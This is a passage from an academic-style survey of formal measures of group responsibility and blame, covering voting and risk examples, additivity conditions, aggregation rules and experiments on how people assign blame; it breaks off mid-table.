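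2. If the three voters count as one agent, that agent cast one ballot for U and two for A. It decided everything and elected A, so its score is 0.
3. Voter 1 belongs to the group of all three, but her score is higher than the group's. Monotonicity therefore fails.

Nothing in the proof depends on voting. Suppose one person leaves a gun unloaded, and another fires it at a prisoner without knowing whether it is loaded. The person who fired is to blame, but a single agent who had chosen to leave the gun unloaded and then pulled the trigger would have known that the prisoner was safe. (Heitzig and Hiller state their condition on luck for a gun that may be loaded for some unknown reason. Independence of others' agency extends it to a gun that another person may have loaded.)

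Monotonicity still fails if we relabel the voters as one forgetful agent instead of merging their ballots, because the relabelled trio has a risk score of 0 if voter 1 comes first in the tree.

Any measure that satisfies monotonicity must fail one of the three demands. Under the guaranteed-likelihood measure, a group's score never falls as members are added, because more votes are fixed and fewer people remain who could lower the likelihood of U. But the measure fails the demand about luck, since in the split vote it gives 0 to voter 1, who would have elected U if either of the others had joined her.

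Heitzig and Hiller also sketch a measure under which a group is responsible if any of its decisions counts as a cause under the NESS test. They expect this measure to meet monotonicity and independence of group composition, but to fail their condition on luck. If U loses, nobody caused its victory, so nobody is responsible.

Giving up the demand about safe control would be strange, because someone who fills in all three ballots, with one for U and two for A, takes no risk of electing U. The choice is therefore whether to give up monotonicity, blame for lucky people, or the treatment of groups as single agents.

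Of these, I think monotonicity is the easiest to give up, at least for organised groups. Suppose a bank clerk enters a fraudulent payment, and a colleague whose job is to check every payment blocks it. The clerk deserves blame, but the bank's procedure worked, so it isn't odd for the bank to deserve less. The case of the three voters is harder because they had no such procedure, and voters 2 and 3 did not set out to cancel voter 1's vote. The trio's score of 0 is best taken to mean only that their three ballots together carried no risk. It does not clear voter 1, whose own score is still 1.

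### Using the highest score of any subgroup

One could restore monotonicity by giving each group the highest score of any group inside it, including itself:

R*(G) = the maximum of R(H) over all non-empty groups H contained in G

A group that gains members keeps all its existing subgroups, so its R* never falls. In the split vote, the three voters together now score 1 because voter 1 alone scores 1.

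But R* violates independence of group composition. Suppose voter 1 comes first in the tree, and we give her the other voters' ballots one at a time, without changing any votes.

1. With three separate voters, R* for the whole group is 1.
2. We hand voter 2's ballot to voter 1, who now casts one ballot for U and one for A. U would still have won if voter 3 had chosen it, so voter 1's risk score is 1 and R* for the whole group stays at 1.
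3. We hand her voter 3's ballot as well. She is now the only agent, so the group has no smaller group inside it. Her risk score is 0, and so is R*.

The score for the same three ballots falls from 1 to 0 only because one person now casts them all. R* therefore drops the requirement that a group count as one agent.

The result for the emissions vote is also hard to accept. The whole world scores 0.9 on R*, although the cap it adopted has a probability of 0.2. Every group that includes the most reckless country also scores 0.9, however much the other members did to offset that country's proposal. Braham and van Hees have a similar worry about blaming people for whatever their fellow members did. R* is more useful as a warning. If a group scores 0, no member or subgroup took a risk and an investigator can look elsewhere, but if the score is high, the investigator still has to find out who took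 the risk.

### Counting only the smallest groups

Some logics of group power violate monotonicity on purpose. Bulling and Dastani, in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, define two kinds of responsibility by what a group could guarantee to prevent:

- A group is responsible for an outcome if it can prevent it and is contained in every other group that can.
- A group is weakly responsible if it can prevent the outcome and no smaller group inside it can.

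There can be at most one responsible group but several weakly responsible ones. In the three-person election, each pair is weakly responsible for U, and no group is responsible. The trio is not even weakly responsible, because any two of its members could keep U out without the third. A single voter is not weakly responsible either, so adding members to a group can create weak responsibility and then remove it.

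Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues explain in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* why many authors count only minimal groups as responsible. Without this restriction, the group of all agents would be responsible whenever any group was. Naumov and Tao accept that result.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The trio gets a 0 because it contains someone whose help was not needed, not because three people who elected U deserve less blame than two of them. Bulling and Dastani say that their concept concerns power and has no moral connotation, and it applies even if the outcome never happens. In one of their examples, two cars will crash if both drivers set off, unless a relative of one driver poisons him so that he cannot drive. Any of the three could prevent the crash alone, so all three are weakly responsible, although nobody thinks the relative should poison the driver.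 For measuring blame, it makes more sense to count every group that contains a minimal one, as Baier and colleagues do.

Minimal groups are more useful for finding people whom others cannot replace. Bulling and Dastani call the agents who belong to every weakly responsible group the most responsible. In another of their examples, agents 1, 2 and 3 can prevent an outcome together, and so can agents 2 and 4. Only agent 2 is in both groups, so it is the most responsible. None of the three voters is most responsible in this sense, because any two of them are enough without the third.

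The restriction to minimal groups also causes a mistake in Bulling and Dastani's proposed test for using evidence about what people did. They remove from the model every course of events that conflicts with the evidence. If a group was weakly responsible before this step but not after it, they hold the group responsible for having acted carelessly. They claim that a group can lose its weak responsibility in this way only if the evidence concerns at least one of its members.

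However, suppose we learn only that voter 3 chose A. Voter 1 could then keep U out alone, so voters 1 and 2 are no longer a minimal group. Under the test, this pair is responsible because of what somebody else did. One could correct the test by checking only whether the group has lost its power to prevent the outcome. Given evidence about the group's own votes in the split election, voters 1 and 2 have lost their power to keep U out, voter 1 alone never had it, and all three together did keep U out. These results match the worst-case scores, so the corrected test also violates monotonicity.

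### Groups that raise a risk

Gladyshev and colleagues also blame people for near misses, but they measure the risk that actually arose instead of the risk each group took. A group is responsible for exceeding an acceptable level of risk if three conditions hold:

- The probability of the harm is now above that level.
- The group had a strategy that would have guaranteed to keep it at or below that level.
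- No smaller group inside it had such a strategy.

Suppose Alice has been drinking and can either take a taxi home, with a 1% chance of an accident, or drive, with a 5% chance. A risk of up to 2% is acceptable. She is responsible if she drives, even if she arrives safely, but not if she takes the taxi and it crashes.

Good luck therefore doesn't excuse Alice, but it can excuse people whose luck comes from other people's choices. In the emissions vote, the tipping probability is 0.2. If the acceptable level is 0.3, nobody is responsible, not even the country that proposed a cap with a tipping probability of 0.9. If the level is 0.1, any three countries could have guaranteed a safe cap but no two could, so the responsible groups are the ten groups of three, including the three most cautious countries. Without the restriction to minimal groups, the definition would satisfy monotonicity, but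 it would still excuse the reckless country whenever others kept the overall risk acceptable.

Gladyshev and colleagues prove that if two groups with no member in common are each responsible for exceeding a level of risk, the combined group is not. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of failing. Either of two engineers could have reduced this to 30% alone, and together they could have reduced it to 10%. If the acceptable level is 30%, each engineer is responsible but the pair is not. If the level is 10%, the pair is responsible but neither engineer is. The stricter safety standard unexpectedly removes each engineer's individual responsibility.

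*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that every member of the group know which joint action would have worked. It also defines two kinds of responsibility that don't depend on a fixed level of risk, one for not keeping a risk as low as possible and one for increasing it.

In one example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and an AI adviser can prescribe one of three treatments, which would reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. If it prescribes either of the two worse treatments, it is responsible for not keeping the risk as low as possible, but not for increasing it. In another example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% chance of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up would raise the chance to 0.005%, and stopping at a parking lot would reduce it to 0. If the car keeps its speed, it has not kept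 the risk as low as possible, but requiring the lowest possible risk seems too strict for highway driving. If the car is required only not to increase the risk, it is responsible only if it speeds up.

The standard of keeping a risk as low as possible also gives a better result in the case of the two engineers. By this standard, a group is responsible if it could have brought the risk below some level, no higher than the actual risk, that no smaller group inside it could have got below. Each engineer could have brought the risk below 50%, and the pair could have brought it below 30%, which neither could do alone. So each engineer is responsible, and so is the pair. A larger group escapes responsibility only if its extra members could not have reduced the risk further.

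## Whether a group's blame is more or less than the sum of its members'

Either engineer could have made the machine safer alone, and together they could have made it safer still. If each engineer is to blame and so is the pair, the pair's blame may be more than, less than or equal to the sum of the two engineers' blame. A measure R is subadditive if R(G ∪ H) is never more than R(G) + R(H) for any two groups G and H with no member in common, superadditive if it is never less, and additive if the two are always equal. Heitzig and Hiller list these as conditions that someone might plausibly want, but do not insist on any of them.

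### What each condition excludes

Subadditivity rules out individual voids, in which a group is to blame but none of its members is. We can apply the condition repeatedly, splitting off one member at a time, so a group's score is at most the sum of its members' scores. If the group scores above 0, at least one member must too. Subadditivity doesn't rule out the more serious kind of void, in which no group is to blame either.

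This guarantee is weak for large groups. If a million people together have a score of 1, the condition holds even if each person's score is only a millionth. The hundred fishermen, whose joint blame is close to 1 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, violate it only if their tiny individual amounts of blame add up to less than their joint blame.

If no score is negative, superadditivity implies monotonicity, as noted earlier, so a group is at least as much to blame as any of its members. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) describes two extremes within one family of logics of action. When a group brings something about, every larger group also does so in some of these logics, while no larger group does in others. The paper finds that neither extreme fits the ordinary idea of group responsibility, and it avoids both by adding a network of cohesion between agents to the logic.

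If no score can exceed 1, superadditivity implies that all the individuals' scores add up to at most 1, so at most one person can be fully responsible. Two shooters therefore cannot both be fully guilty, and ten soldiers in a firing squad can have an average score of at most a tenth, which is the dilution that Braham and van Hees's view avoids. Someone who thinks that each soldier is fully responsible, and wants to express this as a score of 1, has to give up either superadditivity or the limit of 1. Subadditivity allows a score of 1 for each soldier and 1 for the whole squad.

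### Harms with a threshold

In many of the cases so far, n people all act, and any k of their acts are enough to cause the harm. Suppose a group scores 1 if its members could have prevented the harm by not acting, given what everyone else did, and 0 otherwise.

To prevent the harm, a group has to leave at most k − 1 acts in place. It therefore needs at least t = n − k + 1 members. The number t is one more than the number of surplus acts, so it measures how overdetermined the harm was. With at least two people, it also settles which conditions hold:

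1. If t = 1, every group scores 1, and the scores are subadditive because 1 ≤ 1 + 1.
2. If t is 2 or more, a single person scores 0 and so does a separate group of t − 1 people, but together they score 1. Subadditivity fails.
3. If 2t is greater than n, there aren't enough people for two separate groups of t. At most one of any two separate groups scores 1, and then their union does too, so superadditivity holds.
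4. If 2t is n or less, two separate groups of t people each score 1, but their union also scores only 1. Superadditivity fails.

When t is at least 2 but no more than half of n, the scores are therefore neither subadditive nor superadditive. They are never additive. With a hundred people, the results are as follows:

| Acts that are enough, k | People needed to prevent the harm, t | Each person's score | Score of all 100 | Which condition holds |
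|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | subadditive |
| 60 | 41 | 0 | 1 | neither |
| 10 | 91 | 0 | 1 | superadditive |

The bottom row describes the hundred fishermen if coordination costs nothing. Superadditivity holds for every k up to 50, and neither condition holds for k from 51 to 99.

The rows for 60 and 10 look the same if we compare only individuals with the whole group, since in both rows each of the hundred individuals scores 0 and the group scores 1. They differ when we compare larger parts. When 60 acts are enough to cause the harm, we can divide the people into two halves of fifty, either of which could have prevented it. Each half then scores 1, for a sum of 2, while the whole group still scores only 1. Whether the whole is more or less than the sum of its parts therefore depends on how we divide the group.

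*Higher-Order Responsibility* gives a small superadditive example, in which the group's responsibility is more than the sum of its members'. Two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and the harm occurs if either dumps it. On the paper's test, a factory is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the other did. Neither could have, so neither is individually responsible, even if only one of them dumps. Together they could have prevented the harm, so the pair scores 1 although each factory scores 0.

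Some of this comes from scoring groups as all or nothing. *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility (Extended Abstract)* (2018) instead uses the structural degree described earlier, which scores a group by the largest share it has in any responsible group. In the threshold case, a group of g people scores g/t, or 1 if g is greater than t. Each person scores 1 when k is 100, 1/41 when k is 60 and 1/91 when k is 10, so the individual voids disappear.

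This degree is always subadditive. In the responsible group where G ∪ H has its largest share, everyone in that share belongs to G or H, so the shares of G and H in that group add up to at least as much. The drawback, as already mentioned for subadditive measures, is that the degree of blame can be small even for a serious harm, such as 1/91 for emptying a lake.

### What everyone else is assumed to do

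The threshold scores measure what a group could have prevented, with everyone else's acts held fixed. Another score could measure whether a group's own acts were enough for the harm, whatever the others did. A group would then need k members to score 1, so k replaces t. These scores are subadditive only if k is 1 and superadditive only if 2k is greater than n.

For a hundred people, this changes all three rows. If all hundred acts were necessary, the scores go from subadditive to superadditive, because now only the whole group scores 1. If sixty were enough, they go from neither to superadditive, because a hundred people cannot form two separate groups of sixty. If ten were enough, they go from superadditive to neither. The case of two shooters whose bullets would each have killed the victim also reverses:

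| Question | Each shooter | Both together | Which condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they have prevented the death, given what the other did? | 0 | 1 | superadditive |
| Were their shots enough for the death, whatever the other did? | 1 | 1 | subadditive |

The same reversal occurs when chance is involved. In the crash at the snowy junction, from *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, neither car brakes. Had they braked, car 1 would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6, leaving a 0.12 risk of a crash. The paper scores each car by how much its failure to brake adds to the risk when the other car brakes. Car 1 scores 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 and car 2 scores 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Together they score 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, which is 0.32 more than the sum of their individual scores.

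But suppose we ask how much each car could have reduced the risk, given that the other did not brake. Car 1 could have lowered the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2, a difference of 0.8, and Car 2 from 1 to 0.6, a difference of 0.4. Together they could still have lowered it by only 0.88, which is 0.32 less than the sum of 1.2.

So whether the pair's blame exceeds the sum depends on whether we assume that the other car behaves well or as it actually did. The facts of the crash do not decide this. The Shapley value, which gives each member its average added contribution, is the same under both assumptions. Car 1's share is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64, and car 2's is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24.

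The Shapley value gives each person at least their individual score when group scores are superadditive, and at most that score when they are subadditive. If we defined a group's blame as the sum of its members' shares, it would always be additive, but Friedenberg and Halpern keep a group's blame separate from that sum.

### When blame simply adds up

In the random dictator voting method, each person votes for one option and a ballot drawn at random decides the winner. Heitzig and Hiller find that a group that casts u of the N votes for the harmful option has a backward responsibility of u/N on every measure except strict causation. In an electorate of 100, a group with 12 votes for the harmful option scores 0.12, a separate group with 30 scores 0.30, and the two together score 0.42.

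Blame is additive here because the voters' contributions do not interact. Each ballot for U adds exactly 1/N to U's probability of winning, however the others vote. In an ordinary majority vote, by contrast, a ballot for U may decide the outcome or have no effect, depending on the other votes.

A lottery does not guarantee additivity on every measure. Heitzig and Hiller also consider a method in which each voter marks a favourite option and a consensus option. If everyone marks the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the favourite on a randomly drawn ballot wins. The negligence measure is again u/N, where u is now the number of group members who mark U as their favourite. But the risk measure is (u + m′)/N, where m′ is the number of voters outside the group.

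Suppose three voters all mark an acceptable option, A, as both favourite and consensus. Each has a risk score of 2/3, because the other two might have marked U as their favourite and B as their consensus. In that case, a voter could have made sure that U lost by marking B, but by marking A she left U with a 2/3 probability of winning. The three voters' scores add up to 2, but the group's score is 0, since A was certain to win. The negligence measure subtracts the risk that no choice could have avoided, which leaves 0 for everybody.

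Accounts that measure a country's responsibility for climate change by its past emissions are additive too. Duties for the future often follow shares of population or economic output, which also add up. These measures are easy to explain and to calculate at any scale. Heitzig and Hiller's example of the two shooters counts against additive accounts. Hiller and Heitzig also object that climate damage does not grow in proportion to emissions. Beyond a certain temperature, for example, an ice sheet may begin to collapse irreversibly.

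A measure can be additive even if the damage is not proportional to emissions, as the sums of Shapley shares show. But shares of emissions cannot represent how one country's effect depends on another's. Suppose that two countries are the only emitters, and an ice sheet collapses if their total emissions exceed 10 units:

| Emissions of A and B | Shares of emissions | Could A alone have prevented the collapse? | Could B alone? | Could both together? |
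|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1/2 and 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 and 12 | 1/2 and 1/2 | no | no | yes |
| 12 and 4 | 3/4 and 1/4 | yes | no | yes |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the group's score is less than the sum of its members' scores in the top row (subadditive), more in the middle row (superadditive) and equal in the bottom row (additive). The top two rows differ in this way although their shares of emissions are identical. Even in the bottom row, the members' scores are 1 and 0, not 3/4 and 1/4.

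A defender of emissions accounting can reply that it is meant to divide costs among countries, so the shares have to add up to the total. That justifies using shares to set payments, as with compensation in general, but it gives little reason to think that they measure how much each country could have done about the collapse.

### How the five measures behave

Heitzig and Hiller's measures assign a number to each decision that a group's members made and add up the numbers. Whether a group's total equals the sum of its members' totals depends on whether the number for one person's decision changes when the observer assesses her as part of a larger group.

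On a fixed tree, the guaranteed-likelihood measure is additive, so a group's blame equals the sum of its members'. The baseline γ(v) is the lowest likelihood of harm over all of the group's strategies and all scenarios, which together cover everything that anybody might still do. The baseline therefore doesn't depend on which moves belong to the group, and a decision gets the same score in every group that contains the person who made it. The strict-causation measure is also additive, because at most one decision on any path made the harm certain, and only groups that contain the person who made that decision score 1.

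This additivity has an odd result when two people shoot at the same moment and either bullet would kill. If shooter 1 moves first in the tree, her shot makes the death certain, so she scores 1, shooter 2 scores 0, and the pair scores 1. If shooter 2 moves first, the individual scores swap. The scores add up only because whoever moves first in the tree gets all of the blame.

For elections, Heitzig and Hiller avoid this by drawing a separate tree for each group, with its ballots first. A group then scores 1 on both measures if it contains more than half of all possible votes for U (u > N/2). Two separate groups can't both do so, so the two measures are superadditive in these elections, as in the unanimous vote, where single voters scored 0 and pairs scored 1.

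The risk measure is subadditive. To see why, take a decision by a member of G, and compare its risk for G ∪ H with its risk for G alone:

1. Choose the scenario in which the decision does the most damage for G ∪ H, and find the best plan that G ∪ H had in that scenario.
2. Now assess G alone, and let H's part of that plan be what the outsiders do. This is one of the scenarios that G has to consider.
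3. Before the decision, G can do just as well in this scenario as G ∪ H could, because H is already doing its part.
4. After the decision, G can do no better than G ∪ H could, because G ∪ H can also change what H does.

The shortfall for G is therefore at least as large as the shortfall for G ∪ H, which means the risk of a decision never rises when more people join the group. The same is true of decisions by members of H, so the total for G ∪ H is at most the sum of the totals for G and H.

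In a single vote, the result also holds if we treat a group's ballots as one choice. If we start from the actual votes and switch first H's votes and then G's to those in the best joint plan, each switch lowers the likelihood of harm by no more than that group's risk score.

A group's risk score can be much lower than the sum of its members' scores. In the vote on an emissions cap, the five countries have individual risk scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.7, but the world as a whole scores 0.2.

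The worst-case and negligence measures can violate subadditivity. Heitzig and Hiller trace this to voids, since both measures can assign responsibility to a group without assigning any to its members. This can happen even when nobody's moves are hidden. Suppose a technician hears a gas alarm. She can call a colleague, who can close the valve by hand, or rely on an automatic valve, which may fail. Nobody knows the odds. She relies on the automatic valve.

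| Measure | Technician | Colleague | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negligence | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The colleague made no decision, so she scores 0. When we assess the technician alone, both of her options could have ended in an explosion, because the colleague might have refused to help. Her choice therefore did not make the worst case worse, and it carried no more risk than the alternative. When we assess both together, they had a completely safe plan: the technician could call and the colleague could close the valve. Relying on the automatic valve was a serious failure compared with that plan.

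Many people would say that the technician was negligent, since she could reasonably expect a colleague to help with a gas leak. The measures leave this out because they treat other people's choices as an ambiguity that no one may rely on. This rule prevents a soldier from excusing himself by pointing to what the rest of the squad will probably do, but it also excuses the technician, because she may not count on a colleague's help.

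None of the worst-case, risk and negligence measures is superadditive, because none of them is monotone. The bank clerk who enters a fraudulent payment scores 1 on all three. Together with the colleague who blocks it, she scores 0. On a fixed tree, the five measures therefore behave as follows:

| Measure | Number for one decision as the group grows | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | stays the same | additive |
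| Guaranteed likelihood | stays the same | additive |
| Worst case | can rise or fall | neither subadditive nor superadditive |
| Risk | can only stay the same or fall | subadditive |
| Negligence | can rise or fall | neither subadditive nor superadditive |

### Rules for combining members' values

So far, the numbers for single decisions have simply been added up, which is only one way to combine them. Hiller and colleagues separate the two steps. They first give each decision by a member a value between 0 and 1, and then choose a rule that turns a list of values into one score for the group. They compare four rules: the sum, the average, the maximum, and the "modified product", which is

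1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

for a list of values r₁ to rₙ. Their example is the operator of a large machine who ignores a warning. Each time the operator carries on, there is a 90% chance of irreversible damage, so each of these decisions has a value of 0.9. Two of them give 0.99, because the first adds 0.9 and the second adds nine tenths of the 0.1 that was left. If the operator then repairs the machine, the score stays at 0.99. If the operator ignores the last possible warning, that decision has a value of 1 and the score rises to 1.

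For the same two decisions, the sum is 1.8, while the average and the maximum are both 0.9, as if the second had never happened. The rules compare as follows:

| Condition | Sum | Average | Maximum | Modified product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score stays between 0 and 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a value above 0 raises any score below 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Increasing one value raises any score below 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
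| The score is linear in each value | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One value of 1 makes the score 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adding a value of 0 changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Repeating the whole list changes nothing | no | yes | yes | no |

(The paper's own table contains two slips. It has the sum staying between 0 and 1, although the text says otherwise, and it denies that the maximum ignores added zeros.)

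Averaging is the least suitable way to combine members' blame. If one person's decision has a blame score of 0.9 and an accomplice's has 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the group would lower its score by bringing in someone who did very little.

The modified product meets every condition except the one about repetition. Hiller and colleagues think failing that condition is sometimes an advantage, as with the operator who ignores the warning twice. They also prove, in Theorem 1, that among rules that stay between 0 and 1 and leave a single value unchanged, only the modified product is linear in each value, unaffected by zeros or the order of the values, and equal to 1 whenever any value is 1.

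The idea of the proof is already clear with two values, x and y:

1. If the score is linear in x, it has the form f(y) + g(y) × x, where f and g are some functions of y.
2. Set x to 0. Zeros change nothing, so the score must be y, and f(y) = y.
3. Set x to 1. The score must be 1, so y + g(y) = 1, and g(y) = 1 − y.
4. The score is therefore y + (1 − y) × x, which equals 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y).

For longer lists, one repeats the argument with the score for all earlier values in place of y. The proof doesn't need the condition about order, which follows from the others.

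The case for the modified product depends mostly on linearity, which is described as "rather strong" in the MATH+ project summary. Without linearity, other rules are possible. One example, not considered in the paper, is a capped sum, which adds up the values and stops at 1. It meets every condition in the table except linearity and the one about repetition, so the choice between it and the modified product depends on whether linearity is worth having.

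The random-dictator vote is a reason to doubt the modified product. Suppose three voters all choose U. Each ballot has a value of 1/3, and U is certain to win, although the three could have made sure that it lost. The capped sum gives the group a score of 1, while the modified product gives 1 − (2/3)³, or about 0.70. If everyone in a very large electorate votes for U, the modified product gives about 0.63.

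The modified product fits the machine better because it works like the probability that at least one of several independent dangers does harm, and the operator created two such dangers, one after the other. The three ballots are not independent. The draw picks exactly one, so their probabilities add up. A rule that uses only the list of values cannot distinguish these two kinds of case. If we merged the three ballots into one choice, its value would be 1 and we would have nothing to combine.

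### Why the whole can differ from its parts

Suppose that each decision had a fixed value, whatever group the observer was assessing. Let x be the score of G and y the score of a separate group, H. The modified product would give the two together

x + y − xy

This is at most x + y, so the rule would be subadditive. It is also at least x and at least y, so the rule would be monotone. The rule could be superadditive only if x or y were always 0.

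Under the other three rules, a group's blame also cannot exceed the sum of its parts' blame. With fixed values, the sum is additive, and the maximum of two scores is never more than their sum. The average for a combined group lies between the averages for its two parts, so it is also subadditive, although it is not monotone.

Under any of these rules, therefore, a group can have more blame than its parts added together only if some decision has a higher value in the larger group than in the smaller one. The modified product can give a larger group less blame than a smaller group inside it only if some decision has a lower value in the larger group. Hiller and colleagues allow both, because in their framework the value of a member's decision depends on which group the observer has in mind. They say this keeps their approach compatible with arguments, such as Tamminga and Hindriks's, that a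 group's obligations are not reducible to those of its members.

It also explains how a group can be to blame when none of its members is, even though all four rules give a group 0 when every value in its list is 0. The technician's decision to rely on the automatic valve has a negligence value of 0 when we assess her alone, so she is not to blame by herself. When we assess her together with her colleague, who did nothing, the same decision has a value of 1, and the pair's whole score comes from it.

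## How people assign blame as groups grow

Most people would probably call the technician negligent, but this is a guess until somebody asks them. Researchers can check such guesses with experiments, and can also test predictions about behaviour, such as whether people take less care when they share responsibility. Experiments cannot show how much blame anyone deserves. Suppose people blame each soldier less as a firing squad grows. Someone who thinks of blame as a single amount to be shared out could count this in favour of their view, but Heitzig and Hiller could reply that observers accept the same bad excuse as the soldiers. The experiment would not settle who is right, though it would weaken the case for a rule that conflicted with the result and was defended mainly as common sense.

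Another difficulty is that "responsible" can mean only "a cause of". *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who was aiming a shotgun at them. Any one of the three wounds would have killed him. The marksmen caused his death, but an inquest ruled that they had fired lawfully. Many of the experiments below measure how responsible people think somebody is, and the results may be weak evidence about blame.

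### Blame in team games

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play a game in a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated figure. They then saw everyone's answers and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. The rule for winning varied between participants. For some, the team's errors had to add up to six or less. For others, no player could be off by more than two. For the rest, a single correct answer was enough.

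Suppose that no player may be off by more than two, and the team loses because John and Toby both are. Three possible rules for assigning responsibility give these ratings:

| Player | Error | In proportion to the error | Only if the player alone could have changed the result | Chockler and Halpern's degree, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
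| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the voters' excuse holds, since John and Toby can each point to the other. Chockler and Halpern's degree, which falls as a person gets further from being decisive, best fitted the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants. The rule based on errors best fitted the other 17, and the excuse rule best fitted none. The median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61 for the degree, 0.46 for the excuse rule and 0.42 for the error rule. The degree does not account for participants' tendency to blame a player more for a larger error even when its size did not affect the result.

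These results show that each player receives less blame as more players fail, but participants might simply have divided the blame by the number who failed. Lagnado and colleagues describe another experiment that tests this. A team of four wins only if players C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. In one case everyone except B fails, and in another everyone except C fails. Three players fail in each case, so dividing by the number who failed would give A the same blame. But participants blamed A less when B succeeded, because the team no longer needed A. When the experimenters changed the rules so that C could replace A and B could not, the pattern reversed.

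This counts against dividing blame by head count, but not against the Shapley value, which would give A no blame if B succeeded and 1/6 of the blame if C did.

Lagnado and colleagues then asked 40 people online to rate player A in teams of different sizes, with different rules for winning. In one set of cases the rules stayed the same, and only A's distance from being decisive varied:

| Other players who would have to change before A was decisive | Average rating of A, out of 100 | Chockler and Halpern's degree, times 100 |
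|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 33 |
| 1 | 58 | 50 |
| 0 (two cases) | 82 and 90 | 100 |

The ratings fall as A gets further from being decisive, though less steeply than the formula predicts. They also depend on how important A seemed before anyone played. In two cases where one other player would have had to change, A's average rating was 25 when the team had depended on A less and 66 when it had depended on A more. Distance from being decisive had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, importance beforehand had 0.67, and a weighted combination of the two had 0.90. (The combination has a weight that Lagnado and colleagues fitted to the ratings, which gives it some advantage.)

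The rule that best described importance beforehand gives full importance to anyone the team cannot do without, and divides importance equally among people who can replace each other. The effect of group size therefore depends on the task. If one bystander is enough to stop an attack, each is less important when there are more of them. If it takes all three bystanders present, each is fully important. Chockler and Halpern's degree does not reflect this difference when nobody helps, because it gives every bystander a degree of 1 where one helper would have been enough, however many bystanders there are.

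### Larger majorities and killings by groups

In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu find that extra votes reduce each voter's responsibility much less than two formal measures predict. In the first of their three experiments, each with 50 participants, five club members voted on proposals that needed a majority. Participants rated the responsibility of each member who had voted with the majority from 0 to 10. Each additional vote lowered the ratings by only about 0.07, so a member of a unanimous five got about 0.14 less than a member of a majority of three. Between those two cases, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/3, and a Shapley share falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

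Members who had voted independently got an average of 7.57. This is close to the view that people are fully responsible for their own part. The results may differ from the earlier ones because Lagnado and colleagues showed four cases side by side, which invites comparison, while participants in the voting experiment judged one case at a time. The club also always had five members, so the experiment varied the size of the majority but not the size of the group.

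All the votes in this experiment were for proposals that passed, so the ratings may be closer to credit than to blame. Another of the three experiments included proposals that failed and found no clear difference between the two.

The remaining experiment replaced the voters with gears in a toy that worked if at least three of five gears turned. Participants rated gears as readily as people, and independent gears averaged 6.73. People don't blame gears, so a high rating on such a scale is weak evidence of blame. However, each additional turning gear lowered the ratings by 0.37, about five times as much as an additional vote. Perhaps people divide responsibility more readily among mere causes than among agents, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

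Connections between members also affected ratings. A voter who knew others could see her vote was rated 8.34, and one who didn't know this was rated 7.90, although their votes counted the same as everyone else's. This result is relevant to whether a group's makeup matters, but it doesn't test independence of group composition, which would require participants to compare two voters with one person who cast both votes, and to rate the group as a whole.

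Research on serious crimes shows more clearly that people can blame members of a group less than someone who acts alone. LMU's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions*, a university press release, describes experiments in which people assigned less punishment to members of a group that had killed someone than to a lone killer, whether the death was deliberate or accidental. But when a murder attempt failed, people punished group members and lone offenders equally. The researchers suggest that people divide blame for the harm among the group's members, and a failed attempt leaves no harm to divide.

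*Sentencing Co-Offenders* (2022) criticises criminal law's rule against dividing a sentence among offenders, because it punishes more than deterrence requires. Suppose two years in prison is just enough to deter someone from stealing 100,000 dollars, and one year is enough for 50,000. Two thieves who plan to steal 100,000 dollars and split it should each be deterred by one year, but the law gives each of them two. The article adds that the rule disadvantages poorer victims, because it often takes several offenders to target the well-off, so the extra deterrence protects the well-off more. Both points concern the effects of sentences, so they could justify shorter sentences even if each thief deserved as much blame as someone who stole the whole sum alone.

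### Punishing the decisive voter

*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) reports an experiment in which people could pay to punish voters. The 144 participants, students in Zurich, formed groups of six. Three members voted in turn, in view of the others, on how to divide 30 points. An equal division gave everyone 5 points, while an unequal one gave each voter 9 and each non-voter 1. One randomly chosen non-voter could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points in total from the voters.

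Before learning how the vote had gone, all 72 non-voters decided what they would do after every possible sequence of votes. The table gives the average number of points they took from each voter. The sums are added here.

| Votes in order | Decisive voter | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unequal, unequal, unequal | 2 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 4.21 |
| unequal, unequal, equal | 2 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 4.04 |
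| unequal, equal, unequal | 3 | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 | 4.14 |
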